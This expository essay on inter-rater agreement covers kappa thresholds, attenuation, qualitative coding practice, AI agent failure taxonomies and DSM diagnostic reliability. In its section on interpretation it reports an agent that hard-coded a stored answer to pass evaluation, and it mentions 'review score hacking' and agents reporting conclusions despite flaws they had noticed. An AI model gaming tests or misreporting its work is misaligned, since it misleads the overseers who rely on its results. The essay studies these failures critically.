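Most papers judge whether agreement is high enough by one of two scales. Landis and Koch (1977) called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff is stricter: he asks for at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. The kappa of 0.76 that Popchanovska and colleagues obtained is "substantial" on the first scale and allows only tentative conclusions on the second. Both invented examples, at 0.60 and 0.44, are "moderate" on the first scale and below the lower limit of the second.

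Nobody calibrated either scale against how often labels of a given quality lead to wrong conclusions. Moons and Vandervieren write that Landis and Koch relied on personal experience with Cohen's kappa for two coders and two categories. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Researchers now apply the Landis and Koch scale to many different coefficients, and the same diagnoses can get a different label depending on which one is used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-authored, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial".

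Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 has a somewhat better basis. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to his remark in 1980 that correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was below 0.8. The remark concerned one use of coded data in one field. Krippendorff later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Psychiatrists, by contrast, have relaxed their standards and now call kappas good that psychiatrists in the 1970s would have rejected.

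A fixed threshold also ignores the number of categories. Suppose each coder picks the right category 85% of the time, spreads the mistakes evenly over the others, and all categories are equally common. Kappa will be 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten, although the coders are equally accurate in both cases. It rises from "moderate" to "substantial" and crosses Krippendorff's lower limit because coders are less likely to agree by chance when there are more categories.

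Krippendorff also made his remark conditional on the disagreements being random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when they aren't. They simulated data with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, and trained a neural network on the result. When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network learned the real pattern even at very low kappas. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test data had the same bias, so the network's score overstated how well it had learned the real pattern. If the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

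People who compare AI models by their failures face a similar danger if, say, one coder judges wordy models more harshly. A high kappa wouldn't rule this out, because a few disagreements about the same model can distort a comparison more than many scattered across models.

### What an average can hide

Suppose two coders assign each of 100 failed runs to one of four categories. They agree that 45 runs are tool errors and 45 are formatting errors. For the other ten, they must decide whether the agent formed a wrong plan or departed from a correct one. Each coder puts five runs in each of these categories, but they agree on only four of the ten, fewer than the five expected by chance.

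Overall agreement is 94%, chance agreement is 41%, and kappa is 0.90, which is excellent on either scale. Yet the codebook failed at the only distinction that required judgement, and that distinction matters for repair. Kappa for "wrong plan" against everything else is only 0.37, and even that is inflated by the coders' agreement about the 90 easy runs.

The same thing happens with real labels. In the mathematics example, the overall figure of 0.69 combined five items whose separate kappas ranged from −0.24 to 1.00. So a paper that presents fourteen failure modes and one kappa hasn't shown that coders can recognise all fourteen. It needs a kappa for each mode, and enough cases of each mode to estimate its kappa.

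Getting enough cases is often the harder part. For the common mode in the first example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.44 to 0.76. For the rare mode, the interval is about 0.16 to 0.73, which ranges from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Both examples had 100 traces, but the second kappa depends largely on the 15 that at least one coder flagged. Halving the interval would take about four times as many traces.

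With six cases, the figure is close to meaningless. Moons and Vandervieren resampled the six mathematics answers 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated agreement each time. Agreement was "substantial" or better in about 89% of the samples and below zero in nearly 4%. At 95% confidence, they could claim only that agreement was at least "fair". Some researchers instead test whether kappa is significantly greater than zero, but Artstein and Poesio point out that this shows only that the coders weren't labelling at random.

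### What unreliable labels cost

Suppose a team wants to know whether a failure mode predicts how long a repair will take. Random mistakes in the labels will weaken the connection they observe, and so will random error in the repair times. Psychologists use a formula for the size of this effect, which they call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of outcome)

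Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between cases. Kappa can be used to measure reliability if the label is yes/no, both coders apply it equally often, and their mistakes are equally frequent and independent.

If the true correlation between category and repair time is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.60 for the labels and 0.80 for the repair times, the team should expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.35. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so the category would seem to account for 12% of the variation in repair times when it really accounts for 25%. If the labels' reliability were 0.44, as it is for the rarer mode, the observed correlation would drop to about 0.30. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.69 with a label reliability of 0.60.

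Unreliability limits validity in this sense. Unless a team knows how reliable its labels are, it can't tell whether a weak correlation reflects an unimportant category or inconsistent coders.

The formula only works for random error. A coder who already knows that a repair took three weeks may search the trace harder and find more wrong with it, which would inflate the correlation instead of weakening it. If both coders know, they may make the same mistakes, which would also raise kappa.

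### Perfect agreement about nothing much

Attenuation sets an upper limit on how well a category can predict outcomes, but even a perfectly reliable label may predict nothing useful. For example, coders would agree completely about which day of the week each run took place, even if the day had no relation to how the system failed.

A more realistic example is a category called "loss of focus", for agents that lose track of what a user asked them to do. Suppose coders apply this label using their own judgment, and their kappa is 0.44. The team is unhappy with that, so it adds a codebook rule that the label applies to any trace of more than 50 steps. Coders now only have to count steps, so kappa, alpha and AC1 all rise to 1.00.

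But the label now records the length of the trace. An agent might spend 60 steps on a hard task without losing track of it, or lose track at step five. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, and here the coders' shared prejudice comes from the team's instructions.

By the attenuation formula, a label with a reliability of 0.44 can have a correlation of up to √0.44, or 0.66, with real loss of focus. If trace length has a correlation of only 0.20 with real loss of focus, the new label's correlation can't exceed 0.20. The team could have more than doubled its kappa and ended up with a much worse measure of loss of focus. Labelling more traces under the new rule wouldn't expose the problem, because every coder who followed the rule would agree.

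## What do the standards of qualitative coding require?

The standards mainly require coders to apply a finished codebook, each working alone, to cases that nobody used to write it. Qualitative coding means labelling interviews, documents or other records by what they mean, and social scientists have argued for decades about how to do it so that other people can check the result. Researchers who read agent traces and name the failures do much the same job, but they tend to follow the procedure of qualitative coding less faithfully than they use its vocabulary.

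### From traces to a codebook

Qualitative coding starts with open coding, in which an analyst reads the records without a list of categories and writes a short label for whatever seems to have gone wrong. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and supporting software on 100 scientific research tasks. Experts then began with open coding, reading complete traces along with the code, data and reports the agents left behind, and noting every failure they saw.

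The analyst compares each new case with earlier ones that have the same label, which Glaser and Strauss called constant comparison. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give explicit rules for this step. They collected agent failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. They merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split a label if failures that looked alike had different causes, warning signs or remedies. They added a new type only when several GitHub records showed it, and after every change they rechecked the records they had already coded. They ended up with 65 types.

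Each category then needs a definition, with rules for what it includes and excludes. When a tool call fails, the coders in Li, Bahsoon and Chen's study choose "tool misuse" if the agent invented an argument. If the request was valid but the outside service was down, they choose "external API/tool failure" instead. If the service returned something malformed and the agent never checked it, they can attribute the failure to both. Without these rules, two coders would probably disagree about what "tool failure" covers.

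The first version of such rules usually needs revision, so coders pilot them on a small batch and compare results. In Li, Bahsoon and Chen's pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because coders disagreed on borderline cases and interpreted fine-grained types differently. Low agreement is useful at this stage because the disagreements show which rules need rewriting.

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, had a similar experience with 101 interviews at policy research organisations. After coding one transcript, they found their codes cumbersome and confusing. They dropped or merged unreliable codes, sharpened the definitions and tried again on a different transcript each time. They needed eleven transcripts before they were satisfied, and still had 60 codes. They had tried not to simplify too much, because a team can make its codes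 reliable by dropping the distinctions it wanted to study.

After the final revisions, the team freezes the codebook and tests it on a new sample. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, did this on a small scale when they reviewed papers on human-computer interaction. Two of them sorted 30 papers by how central qualitative methods were and agreed on every one. They then sorted 70 more, disagreed on seven, and reported a kappa of 0.849 for those 70 alone. Pooling all 100 papers would probably have produced a higher kappa.

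Some teams now give the open coding to a model. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied groups of AI agents that discuss a medical question and settle on an answer. A language model read 720 logs of these discussions and proposed labels, which two clinical experts consolidated into ten failure modes. This saves a lot of time, but the experts could consolidate only the failures the model had labeled. To check for others, Zhu and colleagues had experts read different logs and gave them a text box for any new kind of failure. The experts reported none.

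### How the choice of unit changes agreement

Two coders can't agree on a label unless they are labelling the same thing. Qualitative researchers call this the problem of unitising, or deciding where one case ends and the next begins. Campbell and colleagues explain that two coders can find the same theme in an interview but mark different stretches of text because only one includes the background.

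Traces have the same problem. If an agent repeats a malformed request several times, one coder may record a single failure while another records one for each request. The coders agree about what went wrong, but most of the second coder's cases have no match in the first coder's list.

The unit may also have made a large difference to agreement in the medical study. Zhu and colleagues had experts judge the same ten failure modes in two ways. In one exercise, two experts read whole logs and ticked every mode that occurred, and the mean kappa was 0.76. In the other, three experts judged whether a given mode occurred at a given step, and the mean kappa was 0.63. Kappa for "suppression of correct minority views" was 0.88 for whole logs and 0.50 for single steps. For "authority bias", where the final decision follows an agent's role instead of its evidence, it was 0.65 and 0.48.

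The exercises differed in other ways too. The step-level exercise had only 40 cases per mode, and an AI auditor had flagged half of them, so borderline cases may have been overrepresented. Still, the difference in unit probably explains some of the gap, because two experts who both tick "authority bias" for a whole log may be thinking of different moments in it. This makes little difference when counting affected logs, but a lot when trying to repair the step where the discussion went wrong.

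Li, Bahsoon and Chen had a model cut GitHub discussions into steps with one fault each before anyone assigned categories. They didn't show it the taxonomy, so the categories couldn't influence the cuts. People then checked the boundaries and merged repeated descriptions of the same fault. The design is sensible, but the coders received cases that were already cut, so the agreement figures only cover the labels. They also don't cover the earlier decision about which steps were failures at all. Only 1,196 of 3,654 candidate steps became cases. A second person reviewed 50 steps that hadn't qualified, but the paper gives no agreement figure for them.

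Fei and colleagues used an AI judge to find failures in all 800 traces and told it to list 25 to 40 distinct issues per trace, or fewer for very limited runs. A script normally rejects a write-up with fewer than 28 issues, and the next attempt must contain at least five more than the rejected one. A second pass then matches the issues to the taxonomy's 45 patterns and counts each pattern at most once per trace. The published total is 12,712, or about 16 patterns per trace. That total partly reflects the quota, and a judge with a quota of five would have found far fewer failures in the same traces.

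### Why coders work alone

Krippendorff separates three things that people call reliability: whether one coder stays consistent over time, whether a coder matches an accepted standard, and whether different coders reproduce each other's labels. In papers on failure taxonomies, the word usually means the third. Campbell and colleagues, who build on his work, require the coders to work in isolation. If the coders settle their differences by discussion, Campbell and colleagues call the result "intercoder agreement" and report it separately.

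Their own codebook had only moderate reliability before discussion but high agreement afterward. The lead researcher knew the subject far better than his assistant, an undergraduate, so some of the improvement may have come from knowledge that the codebook didn't contain. The assistant may also have deferred to him because he was senior. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) discusses unequal power, conformity and a "tit-for-tat" problem, in which coders trade concessions. All of these can raise the final agreement figure without making the codebook any clearer to someone who didn't take part in the discussion.

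Discussion is still often the best way to choose the final label for a hard case. Li, Bahsoon and Chen calculated kappa first, then settled disagreements by returning to the original evidence. If a team resolves every disagreement before calculating kappa, the result is 1.00 however bad the codebook is.

Showing coders the same information can also make their judgments less independent. If both see a model's suggested label, they may agree only because both accepted it. The experts in the medical study saw the correct answer to each question because they needed it to judge whether the agents had suppressed a correct minority view. But knowing the answer may have pushed both experts in the same direction when they coded authority bias, because a decision looks more like blind deference once an expert knows it was wrong.

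### Five rounds and a kappa of 0.85

Fei and colleagues report the highest agreement of the three AI studies, but their test is the weakest. Three experts independently labelled 50 traces using the taxonomy. The team then added, merged or clarified categories, and repeated the exercise until the experts reached consensus. Kappa in the fifth round was 0.85. Fei and colleagues mention no other sample, even after the last revision, and don't report kappa for the first four rounds.

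Reusing the same traces inflates agreement even if the coders are honest. Suppose two coders agree on 40 traces out of 50. They discuss the other ten and write ten new rules, each of which settles one trace. When they code the same 50 traces again, they agree on all of them. On 50 new traces where none of those rules applies, they would still agree on only about 40.

Using new traces in every round would avoid this, but a team that stops as soon as it reaches a target will still tend to stop on a round where kappa is high by chance. Suppose the true kappa for a failure mode is 0.70 and the team wants 0.80. If each round has 80 new traces and about half of them contain the failure, the standard error of kappa is about 0.08, so each round has roughly an 11% chance of reaching 0.80 by luck. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 43%, even if the revisions improve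 nothing. When that happens, the team will report a kappa of about 0.84 on average.

The remedy is to freeze the codebook once the team is happy with it, code one more sample and publish that result, whatever it is. This takes fairly little work. If the result is bad and the team revises the codebook again, it needs another new sample.

Fei and colleagues may well have improved their taxonomy by revising it, but we can't tell from the 0.85 whether a fresh sample would have given 0.80 or 0.60. They also call the figure Cohen's kappa, which compares two coders, and don't explain how they combined the results from three.

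The average is also a problem because it covers 45 patterns that are not equally easy to recognise. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree more easily on failures that leave a concrete artifact, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning. They treat their results for the second group as less certain but give no separate kappa for it. That group includes "uncorrected self-awareness", in which an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then reports the conclusion anyway. It is the most common pattern, appearing in 82.5% of traces, and is important evidence for the paper's main conclusion, that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" of checking and revising their work. That conclusion therefore relies on the categories that coders probably found hardest to agree on.

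At the other extreme, "review score hacking" appears in one trace out of 800. A random sample of 50 would have about a 6% chance of including that trace, so the agreement figure almost certainly contains no evidence about whether coders can recognise this failure mode.

### A new coder, or new cases

Li, Bahsoon and Chen compared the failure types chosen by their main annotator with those chosen by a language model. Kappa was 0.72 for the records from research papers and 0.81 for those from GitHub. They describe this as agreement between a human and a model. To measure agreement between humans, they brought in a second person with 14 years of experience in computer science, who trained on separate cases and saw neither the earlier labels nor the model's output.

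On 80 records from research papers, the two people's kappa for failure type was 0.72, the same as the model's. On 150 GitHub failures, it was 0.65 and the model's was 0.81, so the model matched the main annotator better than another person did. The samples were different, which could explain part of the gap. Li, Bahsoon and Chen also used model suggestions to propose candidate labels, some of which may have influenced the main annotator.

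The coders also recorded who or what was responsible for each failure, the stage at which it arose and the agent capability involved. Kappa for these ranged from 0.67 to 0.71 for the GitHub failures and from 0.61 to 0.79 for the research papers. These results are respectable on the usual scales, but similar kappas can correspond to quite different rates of disagreement. If the 150 GitHub failures had the same mix as the full GitHub collection, a kappa of 0.65 for failure type means that the two coders chose the same type about 69% of the time. A kappa of 0.69 for stage means that they agreed about 88% of the time, because 77% of the GitHub failures belong to a single stage and chance agreement is therefore high. A developer who relies on the failure type should expect another coder to disagree on roughly three cases in ten.

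The second coder was new to the study but labeled cases from the collection that had shaped the codebook, since Li, Bahsoon and Chen had added types when GitHub failures fit none of the existing ones. They later applied the frozen taxonomy to 69 failures from more recent papers, and 68 fit. This tested coverage, but they report no agreement figure for it. Having a second person label those 69 failures would have tested reliability on new cases for little extra work.

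Of the three studies, the one by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to the standard procedure. They drew a sample from the 2,880 logs that they hadn't used to build the codebook, with equal numbers from every combination of dataset and agent framework. Two experts labelled the sample separately. Zhu and colleagues published a kappa for each of the ten modes, from 0.65 for authority bias to 0.88 for both minority suppression and failure to use specialist knowledge.

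The paper's methods section describes 360 logs, but its results table refers to 330 shared cases and doesn't explain the difference. The paper also describes the two experts who labelled the logs in the same words as the two who consolidated the codebook, and doesn't establish whether they were the same people. If they were, the mean of 0.76 shows that the people who wrote the definitions understood them in much the same way, and newcomers with only the codebook might agree less.

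### Does interpretation need agreement?

Some qualitative researchers think agreement statistics are the wrong test. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed an approach called reflexive thematic analysis, treat coding as interpretation that depends on who is reading. On their view, two people who find different things in the same interview haven't necessarily made a mistake, and close agreement may only mean that someone trained them to read the same way.

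O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge this controversy but argue that checking agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues think whether to measure agreement depends on the kind of research. They advise against agreement statistics when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis, or when the researcher is embedded in the setting and others can't interpret the notes. Pursuing reliability then could make researchers less sensitive to nuance and push out minority perspectives. Of the 251 qualitative papers they examined that described their analysis, 139 mentioned some form of agreement but only 32 used a statistic to measure it.

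They do recommend measuring agreement when several coders apply an existing codebook or when researchers want to report quantities. The three AI studies report many quantities. Fei and colleagues compare eight systems by their total failures, which range from 1,396 to 1,818. Li, Bahsoon and Chen report that failures of external tools make up 26.3% of their GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those from research papers. Zhu and colleagues put authority bias at 28.76% of cases. Braun and Clarke's objection doesn't apply to figures like these, because a rate compared across models or sources is a measurement. Readers will reasonably assume that another team using the same codebook would get about the same number.

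The objection is much stronger for open coding, which aims to find out what can go wrong. In one trace, Fei and colleagues found an agent that was supposed to search for the best solution to a problem in quantum error correction. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer and ran the real search only if a setting was turned on, which it wasn't during evaluation. Anyone who reads the code can see this, so nobody needs a kappa to establish that it happened. Agreement between coders starts to matter when researchers want to know how often agents do this, or which models do it most.

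## How did psychiatry come to doubt its own diagnoses, and has agreement improved?

Psychiatrists began to doubt their diagnoses when studies showed how much a diagnosis depended on who made it. Agreement looked much better around 1980, when the American diagnostic manual adopted explicit rules, but more demanding studies have since found levels close to those that first raised doubts. It's hard to say how much of the improvement was real, because both the diagnostic rules and the methods of measuring agreement changed.

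### The same patient in New York and London

In the 1960s, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than psychiatrists in London, who were more likely to diagnose manic-depressive illness (now called bipolar disorder). The US-UK Diagnostic Project tried to find out whether the patients differed or the psychiatrists used the same words differently. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016), the researchers interviewed patients using a common format, had psychiatrists rate videotaped interviews and reviewed case records. They concluded that inconsistent methods of diagnosis explained the large discrepancies. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York psychiatrists diagnosed with schizophrenia.

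Psychiatrists who watched the same videotape saw the same patient, so differences between patients couldn't explain their disagreements. The project also exposed a problem that a study within one city would have missed. Even if all the psychiatrists in New York had agreed with each other, they could still have disagreed with psychiatrists in London.

Agreement between colleagues wasn't high either. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and chose the same specific diagnosis for 54% of them. They agreed more often, 81% of the time, when both were certain.

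In 1974, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reanalysed earlier studies using kappa. They regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory. Kappa was 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety, and 0.41 for affective disorders (depression and mania together). They concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

*How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, a critical essay from Mad in America, suggests that Spitzer used kappa to demonstrate a crisis he already thought he knew how to fix. That may be true, but the kappas were low regardless of his motives. His choice of 0.7 as the threshold is easier to question, and psychiatrists later questioned it.

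### Rules in place of descriptions

Spitzer went on to lead the work on DSM-III, the third edition of the American manual, which appeared in 1980. He built on criteria that a group of psychiatrists in St. Louis had published in 1972. Under the older manuals, a psychiatrist judged whether the patient fit a general description of a disorder. Under DSM-III, the psychiatrist checked the patient against a list of symptoms and applied rules about which other disorders to exclude. The current definition of alcohol use disorder, for example, lists 11 symptoms. The disorder is mild if the patient has at least two of them, moderate with at least four, and severe with at least six.

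DSM-III also removed theories about causes from its definitions. DSM-II had kept a classification based on psychoanalytic ideas about why people became ill. Psychiatrists who rejected those ideas could use the same new criteria as colleagues who accepted them.

The St. Louis criteria included a residual category, "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", which their developers found applicable to as many as a third of their cases, according to Surís and colleagues. Strict criteria may therefore improve agreement partly by leaving ambiguous patients without a specific diagnosis. The kappas for the named disorders don't show how many patients were left out.

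Spitzer's team tested drafts of DSM-III in clinics. *DSM-III field trials* (1979) reports the first phase, with 281 adult patients. Some pairs of clinicians judged the same interview, and others interviewed the patient separately. For the main psychiatric disorders, overall kappa was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, which were grouped together, the figures were 0.61 and 0.54. The manual reported an overall kappa of 0.72 for the main disorders, just above Spitzer's threshold, with 0.81 for schizophrenia.

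These results were less solid than they looked. Regier, Narrow and colleagues, who ran the later DSM-5 trials, point out in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) that many diagnoses in the DSM-III trials had fewer than six patients, and that the kappas had no confidence intervals. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three patients or fewer. The clinicians also chose which patients to enter, and the organisers trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. Kirk complains in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* that field trial data rarely became public until the manual's developers had made most of the major decisions.

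There was already some evidence that explicit criteria didn't fully solve the problem. In 1977, the psychiatrist John Helzer and his colleagues had tested the reliability of diagnoses made with such criteria and structured interviews. Their kappa was 0.82 for mania but 0.58 for schizophrenia, almost the same as Spitzer and Fleiss had found for schizophrenia in the older studies.

After DSM-III, few researchers checked how well clinicians agreed in ordinary practice. Boberg and colleagues think this was possibly because the DSM-III trials had seemed so successful. The trials for DSM-IV, published in 1994, concentrated on how new criteria would change the number of people with each diagnosis. When researchers did measure reliability, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape.

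### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for DSM-5 were much larger and harder to pass. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients at 11 academic centres. More than 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician, between four hours and two weeks after the first. The researchers chose this interval so that few patients would recover or develop a new disorder between interviews.

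The researchers randomly assigned two clinicians to each patient. Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew what the other had concluded. Each interviewed the patient in their usual way, then completed a computerised checklist of criteria. The researchers accepted patients with unclear symptoms or several disorders at once, whom earlier trials had often excluded. They also recruited extra patients with rarer diagnoses, then weighted the results to reflect each clinic's normal mix of patients.

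They obtained 23 usable kappas, 15 for adults and eight for children and adolescents. The median was 0.46, the same as for schizophrenia. Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, had the highest kappa at 0.78, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) also did well at 0.67. Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 and generalised anxiety disorder 0.20. A proposed new diagnosis, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, had a kappa of almost exactly zero in adults. According to Psychiatric News (2012), the manual's developers substantially revised or dropped the diagnoses with the worst results.

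Boberg and colleagues collected the main figures from the four sets of studies:

| | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III, 1980 | DSM-5, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41* | 0.82 | 0.83* | 0.56 |
| Depression | 0.41* | 0.55 | 0.83* | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

*One figure for all affective disorders, including both depression and mania.

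Different study designs probably explain much of the drop in kappa after 1980, along with the broader categories in the older studies. The anxiety row in the table, for example, compares a whole group of disorders with a single one. New wording can't explain why the DSM-5 kappas for major depression and generalised anxiety were so low. The criteria for major depression were the same as in DSM-IV, and when Regier and colleagues calculated kappa for generalised anxiety using both the old criteria and the proposed ones, it made little difference.

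For a yes/no diagnosis, the version of kappa in these trials is the chance that the second clinician makes the diagnosis if the first one did, minus the chance if the first one didn't. At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression by the new criteria, and kappa was 0.25. The second clinician therefore had about a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first one had, and a 27% chance if the first one hadn't.

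Houston also had 57 patients in its depression group who completed both interviews. A clinician who knew or had screened them had already recorded that they met the criteria for major depression. Only 28 got that diagnosis from either of the two new clinicians.

Regier and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to comorbidity, which means having more than one disorder at once. Suppose a patient has symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician may record all four diagnoses, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms and records only that. They then disagree on three of the four diagnoses. DSM-III largely avoided this problem because its rules let a more severe disorder override a milder one. Later editions removed many of those rules because applying them discarded useful information about patients. DSM-III's higher kappas may therefore be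 partly due to a coding rule that hid overlap, just as allowing only one label per failure can hide overlap in a taxonomy of AI failures.

Comorbidity is a plausible explanation for the low kappas, but they are still a problem. Most of the Houston patients with any of these four conditions had at least two of them, so a diagnosis that clinicians can agree on only when it occurs alone will often be unreliable in an ordinary clinic.

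The averages also hid large differences between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, with a pooled value of 0.56. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, with a pooled value of 0.54. The pooled values don't describe any of these clinics well. A team that tested its codebook at only one site could have reported excellent or poor reliability, depending on the site.

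### How 0.5 became "good"

Regier and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most of the diagnoses they could test adequately had "good to very good reliability". On their scale, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 was good and 0.60 to 0.79 was very good. Fourteen of the 23 results fell in those two ranges. Only one, for major neurocognitive disorder, would have passed Spitzer and Fleiss's threshold of 0.7.

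The people who designed the trials had defended lower standards in a January 2012 article, "DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?", by Helena Kraemer, a statistician who advised the DSM-5 task force, and four colleagues. Psychiatric News reported that researchers were still analysing the results at that point, so the group had at least published its standards before the results came out.

Kraemer and her colleagues argued that critics expected more of psychiatry than of the rest of medicine. When two doctors judge the same X-ray or other material, kappa is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Studies in which two doctors examine the same patient separately are rare, and they often find less agreement. Kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. On this evidence, they thought 0.4 to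 0.6 was a realistic goal for DSM-5 and 0.6 to 0.8 would be "cause for celebration". They called 0.2 to 0.4 "acceptable", but that range had been relabelled "questionable" by the time the results appeared.

Spitzer and his colleagues replied that the DSM-III trials had already reached a kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews, so clinicians could achieve at least 0.6 in real practice, and anything lower was a cause for concern. They added that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Low agreement in another field shows that the problem is common, but doesn't make it acceptable. Another critic, writing in Psychiatric Times, called the new standard "a drastic lowering of the bar".

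The designers answered that the 0.66 was probably too high, because the clinicians had picked their own patients and nobody had ensured that they worked independently. The designers were probably right, so Spitzer's figure is weak evidence of what ordinary clinics can achieve. They also said they would accept a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a few random errors can outnumber the real cases. That doesn't help much with depression, which 19% to 37% of patients at the four adult sites had by the DSM-5 criteria. All but one of those sites had a kappa below 0.3 for it.

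The comparison with medicine also leaves out what happens after the first examination. A doctor who suspects anaemia from a pale eyelid can order a blood test, but there is no blood test for depression. Psychiatrists can see the patient again. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, notes that the trials didn't measure how much reliability improves when the same clinician follows a patient over time. A kappa of 0.28 after one interview may be tolerable if the diagnosis remains provisional, but it's more worrying if the patient starts treatment the same day and nobody reconsiders the diagnosis.

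### One interview or two

Both sides of this dispute accepted that measured agreement depends on how researchers collect the two opinions. Two clinicians who judge one recorded interview hear the same questions and answers, but if each conducts a separate interview, they may ask different questions and the patient may describe the same week differently. Separate interviews can therefore add to the disagreement that clinicians would have when judging the same answers. In the first phase of the DSM-III trials, using separate interviews lowered kappa for the main disorders from 0.78 to 0.66.

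In 2015, the psychologist Michael Chmielewski and his colleagues found a much larger gap, using DSM-IV diagnoses and a structured interview. With the same diagnostic criteria, the mean kappa was 0.80 when a second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview (49 patients) and 0.47 when a different clinician interviewed the patient again (218 patients). The first figure resembles the results of the DSM-IV trials and the second those of the DSM-5 trials, so a change of method alone could account for most of the apparent decline.

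Recordings can inflate agreement because the second clinician depends on the first one's choices. If the interviewer decides early on that a patient isn't depressed and skips the follow-up questions, the listener has no answers that could support a different conclusion. Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis* lists other differences between clinicians that a shared recording removes: how skilfully they interview, how they manage their time, how many criteria they cover, and whether they have information from other people.

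Separate interviews can also underestimate how well clinicians agree, because patients don't always give the same answers twice. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people the same standardised interview twice, nine days apart on average. For most disorders, more people met the criteria in the first interview than in the second. Clinical judgement can explain little of that difference, because the questions were scripted and a computer applied the diagnostic rules. The people may have changed, remembered things differently or grown tired of answering yes to questions that led to more questions.

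Most studies of AI failure taxonomies use the equivalent of the recorded interview, in which two coders read the same trace and so see the same evidence. The equivalent of a second interview would be to run the same system on the same task again and have another coder label the new trace.

These two designs can give very different results even if the coders never make a mistake. Suppose an agent always fails a certain task, with a tool error in 60% of runs and a wrong plan in the other 40%. Two perfect coders will always agree if they read the same trace, but only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if they read traces from different runs.

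Which figure matters depends on what the team wants to claim. A team counting the failures in a fixed set of traces needs coders who agree about each trace. If it also wants to claim that the system is prone to wrong plans, it needs to know whether other runs would lead to the same conclusion, which a kappa of 0.85 for shared traces doesn't measure. AI researchers can study this more easily than psychiatrists, since they can run an agent a hundred times on the same task, and it won't remember earlier runs unless they give it access to them.

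### Nine written cases

The survey by Boberg and colleagues, published in July 2026, replaced the interview with written cases. The 1,038 doctors worked in adult psychiatry in 19 countries, 15 in Europe and four in South America, and picked each diagnosis from a list of 30. They used ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, which also has explicit criteria. Alpha was only 0.48, even though the doctors all had the same information about each case and the researchers counted closely related diagnoses as matches.

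Experience made no significant difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for fully qualified psychiatrists and 0.45 for both those still in training and other doctors. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience didn't agree significantly more than those with fewer than five. Experience may make doctors more consistent in their own habits without bringing those habits closer to other doctors' habits.

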